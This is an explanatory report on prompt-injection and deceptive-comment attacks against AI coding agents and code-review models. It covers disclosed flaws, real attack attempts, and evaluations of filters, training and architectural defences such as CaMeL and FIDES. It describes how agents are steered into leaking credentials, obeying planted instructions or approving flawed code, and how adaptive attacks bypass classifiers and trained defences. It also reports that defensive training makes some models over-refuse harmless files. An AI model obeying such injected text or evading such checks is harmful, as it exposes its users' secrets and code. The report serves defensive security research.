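| Gemini CLI | Stealing an API key and a GitHub token, with a possible route to changing Gemini CLI's own code | A patch and an advisory with the maximum severity score, 10.0 |
| Codex | Changing standing instructions that the agent would follow in later stages | A patch |

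All three vendors had fixed the reported flaws before Novee published the details, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、Google、OpenAIのコーディングエージェントに重大な脆弱性 認証情報窃取などの恐れ* (2026). The patches and severity scores make the findings more credible than a security company's claims alone would be.

Meged places most of the blame on the harness, the software around the model that runs its commands and checks its permissions. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), he says that prompt injection was "just the delivery mechanism". For example, a harness may approve a command because it only reads information. A later step may publish the agent's output because the agent normally reports its results. Each decision seems reasonable alone, but together they let the agent publish any password the command reads.

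One of the Claude Code flaws, CVE-2026-54316, involved a list of websites that the agent could visit without asking. The list included Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Vulners' *CVE-2026-54316 Claude Code* explains that the approval covered every page on the site, including pages an attacker controlled. A deceived agent could send stolen information to such a page in an apparently ordinary request. The flaw affected versions from 0.2.54 up to, but not including, 2.1.163. It was not easy to exploit because the attacker also had to misuse the outside website.

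The Codex attack relied on several stages of a pipeline sharing the same files. Codex's sandbox protected certain files from changes, but a mistake left the agent's standing instructions unprotected. An attacker who deceived the agent in one stage could therefore leave instructions that the agent in the next stage would accept as its owner's. This can be worse than deceiving the agent in a single run if the later stage has access to more credentials.

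Anthropic patched Claude Code several times during Meged's research. He says that each patch closed the hole he had reported but also showed him where to look next. By the final round, he could still recover secrets without contacting an attacker's server, writing any files or leaving any logs. Fixing one route may therefore make users overconfident if the agent still reads strangers' text and holds the same secrets. According to Arent's notes on Meged's talk, Anthropic's own documentation warns of prompt injection and states that attackers can get round the filter that cleans incoming text.

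Other researchers found similar attacks. *Lessons from the Claude Code GitHub Action RCE* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a flaw that GMO Flatt Security disclosed on 1 June in the add-on that runs Claude Code in GitHub's pipelines. An outsider could steal credentials and add malicious code to any repository that used the vulnerable setup. Pillar Security's *A WIF Of Fresh Access* describes an attack that began with a public issue on Gemini CLI's repository and extended beyond it, gaining permission to edit a Google Cloud project.

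These were all demonstrations by researchers. PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD (CVE-2026-54316, CVE-2026-12537)* states that nobody had confirmed widespread exploitation of the Novee flaws when they became public. However, Aikido, a security company, found real pipelines outside the vendors' own projects that exposed agents to untrusted text in the same way.

### Flaws that don't require deceiving the model

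An attacker can also use a repository to attack a coding agent without misleading its model. The security company Check Point reported flaws in how Claude Code handled a project's settings, which come with the repository. One setting determined where Claude Code sent its requests to the language model. An attacker could change it to their own server, and Claude Code would send the user's API key there before asking whether the user trusted the project. If the user's team shared files through Anthropic's service, the key could also give access to those files.

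A model that recognised every prompt injection would not have prevented this, because the harness sent the key before the model judged anything. Check Point had found ordinary software bugs, which Anthropic fixed by changing the program.

Meged demonstrated a similar bug in Gemini CLI. According to Novee (2026), the program could automatically trust files and settings read at startup, and an attacker could use them to run code before the sandbox started. The attack needed no response from the model, so it had none of the randomness of prompt injection. Google gave the flaw the maximum severity score and patched it.

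A repository can also run commands through the settings of Git, the program most developers use to store versions of their code, because those settings can name other programs for Git to run. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reports eight flaws in the handling of these settings that let a repository run commands through seven coding agents. Four had no patch when the article appeared.

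Users can do different things about prompt injection than about a software bug. Once a vendor has fixed a bug, users can install the new version and test whether the same attack still works. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, compares Friendly Fire on this point with GhostApproval, an attack that exploited the way agents followed links between files. Several vendors fixed GhostApproval by making their agents check where a link leads. Friendly Fire has no equivalent fix, because users often want the agent to run a project's security checks.

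Many attacks combine misleading text with overly broad approvals. In the Claude Code attack through Hugging Face, the text made the agent send information and the approval let the information out. The attack needed both, so narrowing the approval stops that route even if the text still misleads the model.

Companies also disagree about when a dangerous behaviour is a bug. Forever Security found that a local web page in a malicious project could read other files on the computer when a developer opened it in Claude Desktop, VS Code or Codex. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic and Microsoft declined Forever's reports because the developer had already agreed to trust the project. But Anthropic accepted a report that Noma Security filed one day after Forever's. Codex and VS Code still had no fix on 29 October.

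Gal Weizman, who wrote up Forever's research, said that coding agents are unusable without that agreement, so everyone gives it. The question is especially unhelpful before a security review, because the developer opened the project to find out whether to trust it. Friendly Fire did not depend on that agreement. Its text was in ordinary documentation, so it did not trigger the warning that Claude Code shows for risky project settings.

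### Attempts and confirmed compromises

Attackers and developers have already put text meant for AI agents into real software. In May 2026 the maintainer of jqwik, a testing tool for Java, added an instruction telling coding agents to delete tests and code. AI Now reports that Claude Code detected the instruction and stopped, while other agents did not. No loss has been confirmed, so this counts as an attempt. It also shows that a package's own maintainer can add harmful instructions, without an outsider breaking into the project.

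The script Cloudflare found in March, which was full of reassuring comments, was also a real attempt to manipulate the reviewer, but its author wanted a false verdict and did not try to make the reviewer run anything.

A larger set of attempts may have taken place in November. A post by rulestack, *83 hidden commands in GitHub issues and PRs targeted CI*, refers to commands aimed at the pipelines of 61 repositories. Pipelines without any AI can also run text from an issue by mistake if they insert it into a command, so the attackers may not have been targeting AI agents. The number of hidden commands also does not establish that any attack succeeded.

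In June, the security company Tenet described an attack called agentjacking. Tenet planted a fake bug report in Sentry, a service that collects error messages from running software, and coding agents that read the report followed its instructions. The Hacker News reports that the attack succeeded 85% of the time. According to the title of Tenet's own account, it hijacked the agent of a company worth $250 billion and more than 100 others. The attack is still a demonstration, because researchers carried it out, but if the title is accurate, it worked outside a laboratory.

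Attackers have also compromised public code in ways that could serve as the first step of Friendly Fire. Khlaaf and Milanov cite the theft of credentials through PyTorch Lightning, a widely used machine-learning library, and the Megalodon attack, which affected more than 5,500 GitHub repositories. Neither is evidence that anyone took over an AI reviewer, but they make it plausible that an attacker could add misleading files to a popular library. A company that has an agent check every update before installing it would then start the attack automatically.

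At least one real compromise probably involved an AI agent in a pipeline. Cline, a coding assistant, used Claude to sort issues opened on its repository. In February 2026, the security researcher Adnan Khan published a demonstration of how an attacker could use the text of an issue, through several further steps, to obtain the credentials for releasing new versions of Cline. About a week later, someone used a stolen credential to publish an unauthorised version, which installed another AI agent on users' computers.

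Other compromises may have gone unnoticed. A project's maintainers can see a stolen key in a public comment, but the last method that Meged used against Claude Code left no logs. Even a company that discovers a theft may not be able to tell whether a manipulated agent or an ordinary bug exposed the credential.

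## How far can filtering and training protect the model?

Attackers can use false safety claims to try to change a detector's verdict, or injected orders to try to change an agent's actions. Developers can try to stop either attack by changing the text the model receives or by training the model to treat that text differently. Researchers have mostly tested filters against false claims in automated code review. They have mostly tested training against injected orders, using agents that handle email, banking and similar tasks, so the training results apply only partly to code review.

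### Telling the model to distrust comments

The easiest defence to add is an extra sentence in the detector's instructions. Thornton told his models to treat all comments as untrusted and to judge only the code that runs. Without this warning, his five commercial models missed 14 flaws in code with false comments that they had found in the same code without comments. With it, they missed four. He also tried telling the models to list where data enters the program, list the dangerous destinations and trace the paths between them. With these instructions, they missed ten. Thornton suspects that the fixed steps made the models less likely to notice race conditions and logic errors.

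The improvement from 14 to four is weaker evidence than it looks. With the false comments present, the same models also found 13 flaws that they had missed without them, so chance may explain many of the 14. Thornton also wrote his comments in advance, and an attacker who can see the detector's answers may be able to revise the comments to make them more effective. Wu and Nita-Rotaru tested defences against comments revised in this way and found that instructions to distrust comments helped little, while removing unverifiable comments helped most.

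A filter that keeps only the comments a model can confirm from the visible code also removes true comments about code outside the excerpt, which are the ones the model needs most. For example, a true comment about `erealloc` could have prevented GPT-4o's false alarm in the CVE-2017-7875 test, but the filter would have removed it because the excerpt did not include that function's definition.

### Four automatic defences compared

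Thornton ran another 4,646 trials with four automatic defences on four of his commercial models:

- A program removes all comments before the review.
- The model reviews the code twice, with and without comments, and reports every flaw that either review finds.
- A program searches the comments for suspicious wording, using about 30 fixed patterns, and adds a warning to the model's instructions.
- A static analyser scans the code first, and the model receives its alerts as hints to check.

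The table shows the share of flaws the models found. The last column covers 57 flaws that undefended models had missed when the code contained false comments.

| Defence | Average | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek Chat | GPT-5.2 | Perplexity Sonar Pro | Earlier misses found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 92.7% | 94.0% | 93.0% | 91.9% | 92.0% | – |
| Comments removed | 93.2% | 96.9% | 89.0% | 95.9% | 91.0% | 17 of 57 |
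| Two reviews | 96.1% | 97.2% | 94.5% | 97.2% | 95.5% | 20 of 57 |
| Suspicious comments flagged | 95.1% | 96.9% | 92.8% | 96.9% | 93.8% | 0 of 57 |
| Static-analysis hints | 96.9% | 97.2% | 96.6% | 97.2% | 96.6% | 27 of 57 |

Hints gave the best result, at 96.9%, but the first row is not a fair baseline. It uses a single set of 100 programs, whereas the 4,646 trials include about 290 for each model and defence. Thornton ran the defences on several sets of comments, and he wrote the most elaborate sets only for 30 programs that were easier than the rest. If 90 of the 290 trials used those easier programs, the average would rise by about 1.5 points even with no defence. This may explain why flagging suspicious comments scored 2.4 points above the first row without finding any of the earlier misses.

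The defences are easier to compare with one another, since they seem to have been tested on the same mix of programs. On that basis, the detection rate was 1.8 points higher with hints than with flagging, and one point higher with two reviews. The last column also needs caution, because the detection rates in the first row imply about 29 misses, but Thornton counts 57.

### Removing comments, or reviewing twice

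When Thornton removed the comments, DeepSeek's detection rate fell from 93% to 89%. He concludes that weaker models need the context that comments provide. But the comments in this test were meant to mislead, so they contained little true information. DeepSeek had also found 89% of the flaws in his original test without comments. Its rise to 93% with false comments was small enough to be chance, and removing the comments may simply have undone it. A false comment denying a particular flaw may also draw the model's attention to that flaw.

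The case against removing every comment therefore depends more on what comments normally contain than on this result. Thornton used short programs that a model could understand without explanation. In a large project, a comment may be the only record of why a missing check is safe.

Reviewing the code twice, first with comments and then without them, keeps the information they contain and limits what a false comment can do. Suppose a comment above the login function claims that an earlier component has cleaned the visitor's input. That claim may lead the model to miss an injection flaw in the first review, but the model can still report it in the second. An attacker who can change only comments cannot suppress a flaw that the second review finds. Misleading names in the code would still affect both reviews.

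The second review doubles the cost and adds false alarms. If each review wrongly flags 10% of sound functions, the two together flag between 10% and 20%, depending on how much their errors overlap. Accurate comments can no longer prevent a false alarm, because the review without comments raises it anyway. Thornton recommends the method only for critical code, such as code that handles logins, encryption or payments.

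### Flagging comments and adding hints

Thornton argues that the comment warnings failed because deception had not caused the earlier misses. A warning about a suspicious comment cannot help a model that would have overlooked the race condition anyway. This fits his finding that difficult flaws mattered more than false comments. The test therefore provides little evidence of how well the warnings work when a comment does deceive the model. An attacker who knows the 30 patterns could avoid them by rewording the comment, and an honest comment about a real security review might match them.

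Hints address the difficult flaws directly. If a static analyser reports a possible SQL injection on a certain line, the model only has to check that line rather than find the problem itself. The model still reviews the code only once, so the cost hardly rises. DeepSeek, the weakest of the four models in the uncommented test, gained the most from hints.

But the choice of programs favoured this defence. Thornton had checked that a static analyser could detect all 100 flaws, so a useful hint was always available. In real projects, analysers can miss most flaws. CodeQL found only 14% of the known flaws in the project-scale test by Li, Jiang and colleagues. In Thornton's test, hints helped the model find 47% of the flaws it would otherwise have missed. If hints were equally effective for flaws the analyser flagged, but didn't help with the rest, an analyser that flags 14% of flaws would let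 the model recover about 7% of its misses (0.14 × 0.47), assuming that the two tools' misses are independent.

The keyword scoring may have favoured hints too, because a model that merely repeated a hint could get credit for a detection. Even so, the models missed 30 of the 57 flaws.

The test also left out false alarms, which matter most for hints because most of an analyser's alerts on a real project can be false. A model needs to rely on the analyser enough to benefit from its hints, but not so much that it passes the false alarms on to the developer.

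### Hiding the pull request's text

Alexopoulos and colleagues tested a different filter on the 32 pull requests that had deceived Claude Code or CodeRabbit. They hid the description, commit messages, comments or a combination of these, and had the same reviewers examine the changes again. The last row shows the original pull requests, which had a plain description and no misleading text.

| Text hidden from the reviewer | Not rejected by Claude Code | Not rejected by CodeRabbit |
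|---|---:|---:|
| None | 17 of 17 | 15 of 16 |
| Description | 5 of 17 | 11 of 16 |
| Description and commit messages | 1 of 17 | 4 of 16 |
| Description and comments | 1 of 17 | 4 of 16 |
| Description, commit messages and comments | 1 of 17 | 3 of 16 |
| No attack | 1 of 17 | 3 of 16 |

Hiding the description alone restored detection in only half of the 32 cases. Claude Code then rejected 12 of its 17 pull requests, while CodeRabbit rejected only four of 15. Of the other 16 reviews, 13 still approved the change and three gave an unclear recommendation.

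Either of the other two channels could mislead CodeRabbit on its own. It let one flaw through when only the comments were visible, and a different one when only the commit messages were. With all three kinds of text hidden, the reviewers accepted only the four pull requests they had also accepted without an attack.

This is strong evidence that the text caused the approvals, since the working code stayed the same. The verdicts on the plain pull requests were also fairly stable. When the researchers repeated each rejected review ten times, Claude Code rejected 14 of 16 pull requests every time, and CodeRabbit did so for 11 of 13.

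The result is a less reliable guide to how well the defence would work in practice. The attacker wrote the text for a reviewer that could read all of it, and the researchers hid it from the reviewer only afterwards. An attacker who knew about the filter could put the misleading information in variable names or documentation, or change the working code, as the attack by Gong and colleagues did. The reviewers could also find the original repair in the project's history, an advantage they would not have with a new flaw.

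Alexopoulos and colleagues did not measure how many sound changes a reviewer would reject because the filter had hidden their explanations. A project could reduce these rejections by hiding only the text written by unknown contributors, but an attacker could take over a trusted contributor's account.

### Marking text that the model should not obey

The other defences were built to stop injected instructions. In the tests that follow, an attack counts as successful when the model follows the attacker's instruction, so the success rates do not measure how many flaws a detector misses.

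Spotlighting marks untrusted text so that the model can tell where it came from. A code reviewer might receive the submitted file between special markers, with an instruction not to obey anything between them. Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, in case the model is no longer following it. Both add little overhead and work with any model, but they depend on the model following the developer's instructions over the attacker's. Ye and colleagues' work on roles found that the style of a passage influenced models more than its label did, which is a reason to doubt that models will do so.

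Early tests used fixed attacks, which made these defences look effective. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. In its main automatic method, a language model proposes many versions of an attack, a program scores how close each came to success, and the model revises the best ones. The paper tested spotlighting and sandwiching on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. AgentDojo's own fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while the adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences.

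Over 500 people also competed to break the defences, producing 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching. One approach that worked against sandwiching was to present the attacker's task as a necessary step towards the user's goal. Repeating the user's request does not help then, because the attacker's task appears to be part of that request. Friendly Fire misled coding agents similarly, by presenting the attacker's program as part of the security test.

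Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a great deal of computing power to find out whether each defence could be broken, so their figures do not show how often an attacker with a small budget would succeed. They also followed each defence's original test where they could, so the percentages come from different tests and cannot safely be used to rank the defences.

### Training the model to ignore orders

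Developers can also train the model to distinguish trusted instructions from untrusted text. Instruction-hierarchy training teaches a model to prioritise the developer's instructions over those in less trusted text. According to *LocalAlign* (2026), StruQ adds reserved markers for trusted commands and untrusted data, and trains the model to follow only the commands. Nasr and colleagues broke StruQ in every case they tried, often with text that imitated instructions from the system's developer.

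SecAlign and its successor, Meta-SecAlign, use preference training. The developers take an ordinary request with accompanying data and insert an order into the data. They then train the model to prefer an answer that does what the user asked over one that obeys the inserted order. The success rate of fixed attacks on AgentDojo fell to about 2%, but Nasr and colleagues reached 96% with their adaptive attack.

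Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, trace part of this weakness to the formula used in training. Let p be the probability that the model in training gives to an answer and p₀ the probability that the original model gives to it. Leaving out a constant factor, the training tries to increase this margin:

margin = log [p(good) / p(bad)] − log [p₀(good) / p₀(bad)]

The "good" answer is the one the user wanted, and the "bad" answer is the one the attacker wanted. Meta-SecAlign calculates all four probabilities on text that contains the attack. Suppose the original model is eight times as likely to give the bad answer as the good one. Once training has made the two equally likely, the margin is log 8, or about 2.1. Because the margin measures improvement over the original model, the formula already pushes less hard, even though the model is still as likely to obey the attacker as the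 user.

SecPO changes only the second part of the formula, calculating it on the same text without the attack. On that text, the original model might prefer the good answer by 1,000 to one. If the trained model finds the two answers equally likely, its margin is −log 1,000, or about −6.9, so training keeps pushing it strongly towards the good answer. SecPO still compares the trained model with the original to preserve its usefulness, but no longer uses the original's behaviour under attack as the standard.

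Chen and colleagues also trained on stronger attacks. For each example, another language model tried up to 240 versions of the inserted order against the model in training, which then learned from the most effective one. This took 18 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors for a model with eight billion parameters. The researchers reused the resulting examples to train Qwen3.6-27B, a larger open model, with these results:

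| Attacks that succeeded against Qwen3.6-27B | No special training | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO with stronger attacks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AgentDojo, fixed attacks | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, up to 800 attempts per task | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
| Text tasks, up to 800 attempts per task | 100.0% | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| 1,838 fixed attacks on agents in 12 fields | 50.8% | 45.9% | 7.6% |

Across the 80 tasks in the second row, the attacker succeeded on 63 against Meta-SecAlign and seven against SecPO. The new model did about as well on ordinary tasks as the original. This is a substantial advance, but the defence's own developers ran the tests, and they used automatic attacks. In the study by Nasr and colleagues, human attackers eventually broke every defence on a selected set of tasks, while automatic search succeeded only 69% of the time. An attacker who succeeds on seven tasks in 80 can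 still do serious damage if the agent holds valuable credentials.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes training models to reason about the user's task instead of looking for suspicious text. Before each action, the model must consider whether the action follows from the user's request. The researchers report that none of six adaptive attacks succeeded more than 10% of the time, and that the average success rates on two models were 2.9% and 3.8%.

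For comparison, He and colleagues tested seven older defences on a small Qwen model. The most successful fixed attack on each defence worked 21.7% of the time on average, and the most successful adaptive attack worked 41.8% of the time. Part of that increase may come from the choice of cases. They ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive ones on only 40, chosen because the model was vulnerable to them.

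### What a low success rate can conceal

An attack can fail because the model resisted it or because the model produced something unusable. *Heads of Security* (2026) found that the scoring affected the 0.5% attack success rate reported for SecAlign on InjecAgent, another test of agents, because it counted invalid answers as failed attacks. The arrangement of the text also mattered. For a model without SecAlign, adding a reminder of the user's request reduced the success rate of a basic attack from 46% to 10%, but a stronger version still succeeded 59% of the time.

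*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) links defensive training to shortcuts that make models refuse harmless requests and perform worse on ordinary text. A model reviewing code would meet many such cases, because source files contain many legitimate instructions, such as installation steps and messages to users. Projects that build AI products also keep prompts for language models in their code. A model that refuses to read these files, or ignores them, could miss a real flaw even when there is no attack.

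### Classifiers that look for injected orders

An injection classifier is a separate, usually small model that reads text before the main model does and blocks it if it appears to contain an attack. Developers can add one without retraining the main model. Nasr and colleagues tested four classifiers and let the attacker see each one's verdict and confidence score. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. Many successful attacks looked like ordinary business messages, so a classifier strict enough to block them would also block much harmless text. Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers useful against unsophisticated attackers.

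This problem is worse because attacks are rare. Suppose ten of 10,000 pull requests contain an injected instruction, and a classifier catches nine of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It produces about 109 alerts, of which 100 are false. For half of its alerts to be correct, it would have to flag fewer than one in 1,000 harmless pull requests. Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks*, report that operators have to run their classifiers at very low false-positive rates, so the classifiers miss more attacks. They work for Cisco, which sells such protection, but they say that, to their knowledge, every current system can be bypassed under some conditions. Cisco responds by updating its filters quickly when new attacks appear.

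MELON, another defence, compares two runs of the agent. The second run replaces the user's request with a harmless one, such as summarising the same material. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the material probably caused it. The adaptive attack by Nasr and colleagues succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of MELON and 95% of the time with that knowledge, by finding text that took effect only in the first run. Because MELON compares actions, it would also be of little use for a reviewer that returns only a verdict.

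### Do defences against orders also stop false claims?

Defences against injected instructions probably offer limited protection against false safety claims. Chen and colleagues aim to train a model to ignore instructions in untrusted text but still use the text as information. A comment that falsely says a gateway has cleaned the visitor's input contains no instruction, so this training does not teach the model to disregard it. Alexopoulos and colleagues distinguish their attack from prompt injection for the same reason. If an attacker also adds an instruction not to report the flaw, the model might ignore that instruction but still treat the claim as true.

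Checking each action against the user's task would also miss a wrong verdict, because the user asked whether the code is vulnerable and "no" is a normal answer to that question. The check could still stop a reviewer from sending a password to a stranger.

Better classification of instructions does not stop false safety claims. *AlignSentinel* (2026) presents a classifier that sorts text into instructions that conflict with the user's, instructions that agree with them, and text that contains no instructions. This should reduce false alarms about legitimate instructions. But a false claim that code is safe contains no instructions, so it would fall into the third group along with honest comments.

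One of the test sets that Chen and colleagues used comes closer to the problem. It included 481 attacks whose instructions closely resembled the user's task, such as text telling a medical agent to give a plausible but wrong diagnosis. These succeeded 55.1% of the time against Meta-SecAlign and 12.3% against SecPO. But the medical text still gave an instruction, whereas a false safety claim would be more like a forged laboratory result in the patient's file, which the agent would need to take into account if it were real.

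Thornton suggests that instruction-hierarchy and preference training may help explain why commercial models resisted his false comments. He did not test this, and the comments hardly changed the average detection rates of the open models either. A model could also have resisted because the flaw was visible in the code. When the evidence is outside the code, as with the gateway's settings, a model can reliably reject a false claim only if it can check that evidence.

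## How can a pipeline stay safe when its model is deceived?

Neither filters nor training can stop every attack, but developers can limit the harm a deceived model does. David C advises them to rely on safeguards that do not use a language model and restrict what the system can do. He suggests estimating the worst result of a prompt injection by imagining that the attacker has direct access to the model's tools. He writes that the task may not suit a language model if an organisation cannot accept the remaining risk.

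He also recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model reads text from someone, its permissions should drop to that person's. A stranger who opens a pull request on a public project can read the code and suggest changes, but cannot merge them or see the project's credentials. Under this rule, a model that reviews the pull request should have no more permissions than the stranger. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from a similar principle, that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a harmful action.

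### Restricting what the model can reach

| Restriction | What it prevents | What a deceived model can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | Changing code or publishing a release | Report that flawed code is safe |
| No credentials on the model's machine | Stealing keys and tokens | Reveal private code that it can read |
| Network access to approved addresses only | Sending data straight to an attacker's server | Misuse an approved address |
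| A new machine for each run | Leaving files that affect later runs | Affect the current run |
| Settings from the trusted branch | Replacing the reviewer's instructions through a pull request | Follow instructions hidden in the code |
| A fixed output format | Posting arbitrary text or links | Choose the wrong answer from the permitted ones |

GitHub applies most of these restrictions in Agentic Workflows, its system for running agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Copilot in development pipelines. Its designers assumed that an agent would try to read and change things it should not (GitHub, *Under the hood*, 2026). By default, the agent works on an isolated, temporary machine with read-only access (InfoQ, 2026). A proxy outside the agent's environment holds the key to the language-model service, so the agent can use the service without seeing the key.

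To post a comment or propose a change, the agent saves a request. An automatic check looks for injected instructions, leaked secrets and malicious code (GitHub's *Threat Detection* describes this step). A separate job with narrow permissions then carries out the request. The check uses AI, so an attacker may deceive it too. The job's narrow permissions are a more reliable protection because text in a pull request cannot expand them.

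Project owners can still undo this protection by granting too much access. In July 2026 Noma Security disclosed GitLost, an attack on an Agentic Workflow that could read private repositories and post public comments. According to Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection*, text in a public issue steered the agent, and the danger came from combining those two permissions. The attacker needed neither a stolen key nor permission to change code. If the agent had been limited to the one public repository, it could not have read the private data.

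Filters that block dangerous commands are a poor substitute for isolation. Adversa AI found ways to bypass them in 10 of 11 open-source agents, according to SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026).

### Safe and unsafe defaults

A pipeline on GitHub follows the steps listed in a workflow file, which is stored in the repository. When a pull request starts a run through the ordinary `pull_request` trigger, GitHub uses the workflow file from the proposed version of the project, so an outside contributor can edit the file to remove the security scan. GitHub limits the damage by giving such runs a read-only token and no other secrets, and project owners can require approval before the runs start. But a missing scan produces no alerts, so the project needs a required check whose settings the contributor cannot change.

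Another trigger, `pull_request_target`, uses the project's own workflow file and gives the run the project's token and secrets. This is safe for simple jobs such as adding a label, but if the workflow downloads and runs the contributor's code, that code can use the secrets. GitHub (2026) calls the trigger one of the most commonly misused. On 18 June it released a new version of its standard download step, which blocks common unsafe uses. The new version does not protect an agent that holds secrets and reads the pull request's title, because the title reaches the agent without a download. The "Comment and Control" attack on Claude Code Security Review used a title this way.

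Agentic Workflows are stricter and by default do not run on pull requests from forks. An open-source project that wants a model to review outsiders' work therefore has to relax this default, though GitHub's *Security Best Practices* advises caution about allowing all forks.

Claude Code and Codex have modes in which a classifier approves commands, and the "Friendly Fire" test used them. Turning on these modes goes against David C's advice. A team that uses them also needs an isolated machine, because the classifier is another model that an attacker can deceive.

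### CaMeL: planning before reading

Two stronger designs aim to guarantee that injected text cannot cause certain actions, even if it completely deceives a model. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich presented the first, CaMeL, in 2025. It divides the work between two models and an interpreter, an ordinary program that carries out the plan. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the process:

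1. A planning model receives the user's request, without any untrusted material, and writes a short program.
2. The interpreter runs the program and calls the tools it names.
3. When the program needs information from untrusted text, an isolated model with no tools reads the text and returns a value.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and the people allowed to read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the security policies and allows or refuses the call.

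For a code review, the program might look like this:

```python
change = read_change(57)
result = ask_isolated_model("Does this change add a vulnerability?", change)
post_comment(57, result)
```

If the pull request contains an instruction to merge it, that instruction cannot cause a merge, because the planning model never reads it and the program has no merge step. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) states that an injection cannot add a call and can only make an answer wrong.

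The labels protect the values that the program uses. In an example from Nikolaou and colleagues, a program finds Bob's email address in a chat channel and sends him a message. Someone who can write in the channel could supply a different address. The program would still follow its plan, but a policy can block the message because the address came from untrusted text.

This guarantee depends on the request being trustworthy, an assumption that Tallam and Miller (2025), who work for a security company, criticise in *Operationalizing CaMeL*. If a developer put the pull request's title into the request, as in Claude Code Security Review, the planning model would read the attacker's text before writing the program. They also object that CaMeL leaves out side channels, which are indirect signs, such as timing, that can reveal secret data.

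CaMeL also relies on its tools doing only what they should. If the program includes a step that runs the project's tests, the interpreter will run whatever code the contributor put in them, so the machine that runs the tests still needs to be isolated.

Another limitation of CaMeL is that it checks each tool call when it happens and has no natural way to express rules about the whole plan. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the plan before it starts. For example, a project could require a maintainer's approval before any merge. If a plan breaks the rule, the planning model receives the failing sequence of steps and tries again. The check simplifies loops, so it can reject some safe plans.

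### Information-flow control: tracking where data came from

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and uses them to decide which actions are safe. Costa, Köpf and colleagues apply it to agents in a system called FIDES (*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, 2025). One label records whether data is trusted, and another records who may read it. If an agent combines trusted and untrusted text, the result is untrusted. If Ann, Ben and Cal may read one file and Ben, Cal and Dee may read another, only Ben and Cal may read a summary of both.

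FIDES uses two main policies. An agent may take a consequential action only if the decision to take it came from trusted data. It may send information only to people whom the information's label allows to read it. Once an ordinary agent has read an untrusted file, everything it decides afterwards counts as untrusted, so under these policies it would soon be unable to take consequential actions.

FIDES avoids this by keeping untrusted data out of the planning model's sight. In a code review, it would work like this:

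1. The agent requests the changed code, and FIDES stores the code in a variable. The planning model sees only the variable's name.
2. The planning model asks an isolated model whether the code contains a flaw and limits the answer to yes or no.
3. FIDES stores the answer in another variable, labelled as untrusted.
4. The planning model asks to post the answer on the pull request, again using only the variable's name.
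5. FIDES checks the policies and posts the answer if they allow a comment to contain untrusted data.

Unlike CaMeL, FIDES chooses one action at a time, so it can reveal a stored value to the planning model if the next step depends on it. A long text could expose the planning model to an injection, whereas a yes or no carries only one bit of information. Costa and colleagues therefore suggest that a policy may allow consequential actions based on such an answer. In code review, this would be a mistake if the action is a merge, because an attacker who can change that one answer could get malicious code merged.

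The formal guarantee covers only direct flows of data. An observer who sees which tools the agent calls may still infer something about the secret data that influenced those calls. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would mean forbidding too many useful actions.

### What the guarantees cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo. Without policies, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, but none succeeded when policies were applied. The table shows how many tasks the agents completed when they were not under attack.

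| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent, with policies | FIDES, with policies |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four groups, the ordinary agent's task completion fell from 84% to 42% when it had to obey the policies, while FIDES reached 50%. Some of FIDES's failures were unavoidable because several banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in an untrusted file, which the policies are meant to prevent. Others came from GPT-4o's mistakes, such as confusing variables or reading untrusted data it did not need. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with policies grew from eight to 16 percentage points.

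The result of zero successful attacks needs two qualifications. The researchers labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so no attack could arrive through a field they had wrongly trusted. Developers on a real project have to label fields without knowing where attacks will come from. The researchers also did not count attacks that changed a text without changing the agent's actions or leaking secrets, so an attack that only produced a false verdict on a pull request would not have counted.

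CaMeL has also scored well on security but poorly on task completion. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against it, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own system. In *Kairos* (2026), 0.4% of attacks succeeded against CaMeL, and it completed 40% of ordinary tasks, whereas undefended agents with capable models completed more than 80%. Both papers present competing systems, and the SecureClaw comparison used an adapted version of CaMeL. CaMeL's performance depends heavily on setup, because its planning model has to write a program before it sees what the tools return. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that CaMeL performed reasonably well only when tool descriptions specified the format of every result.

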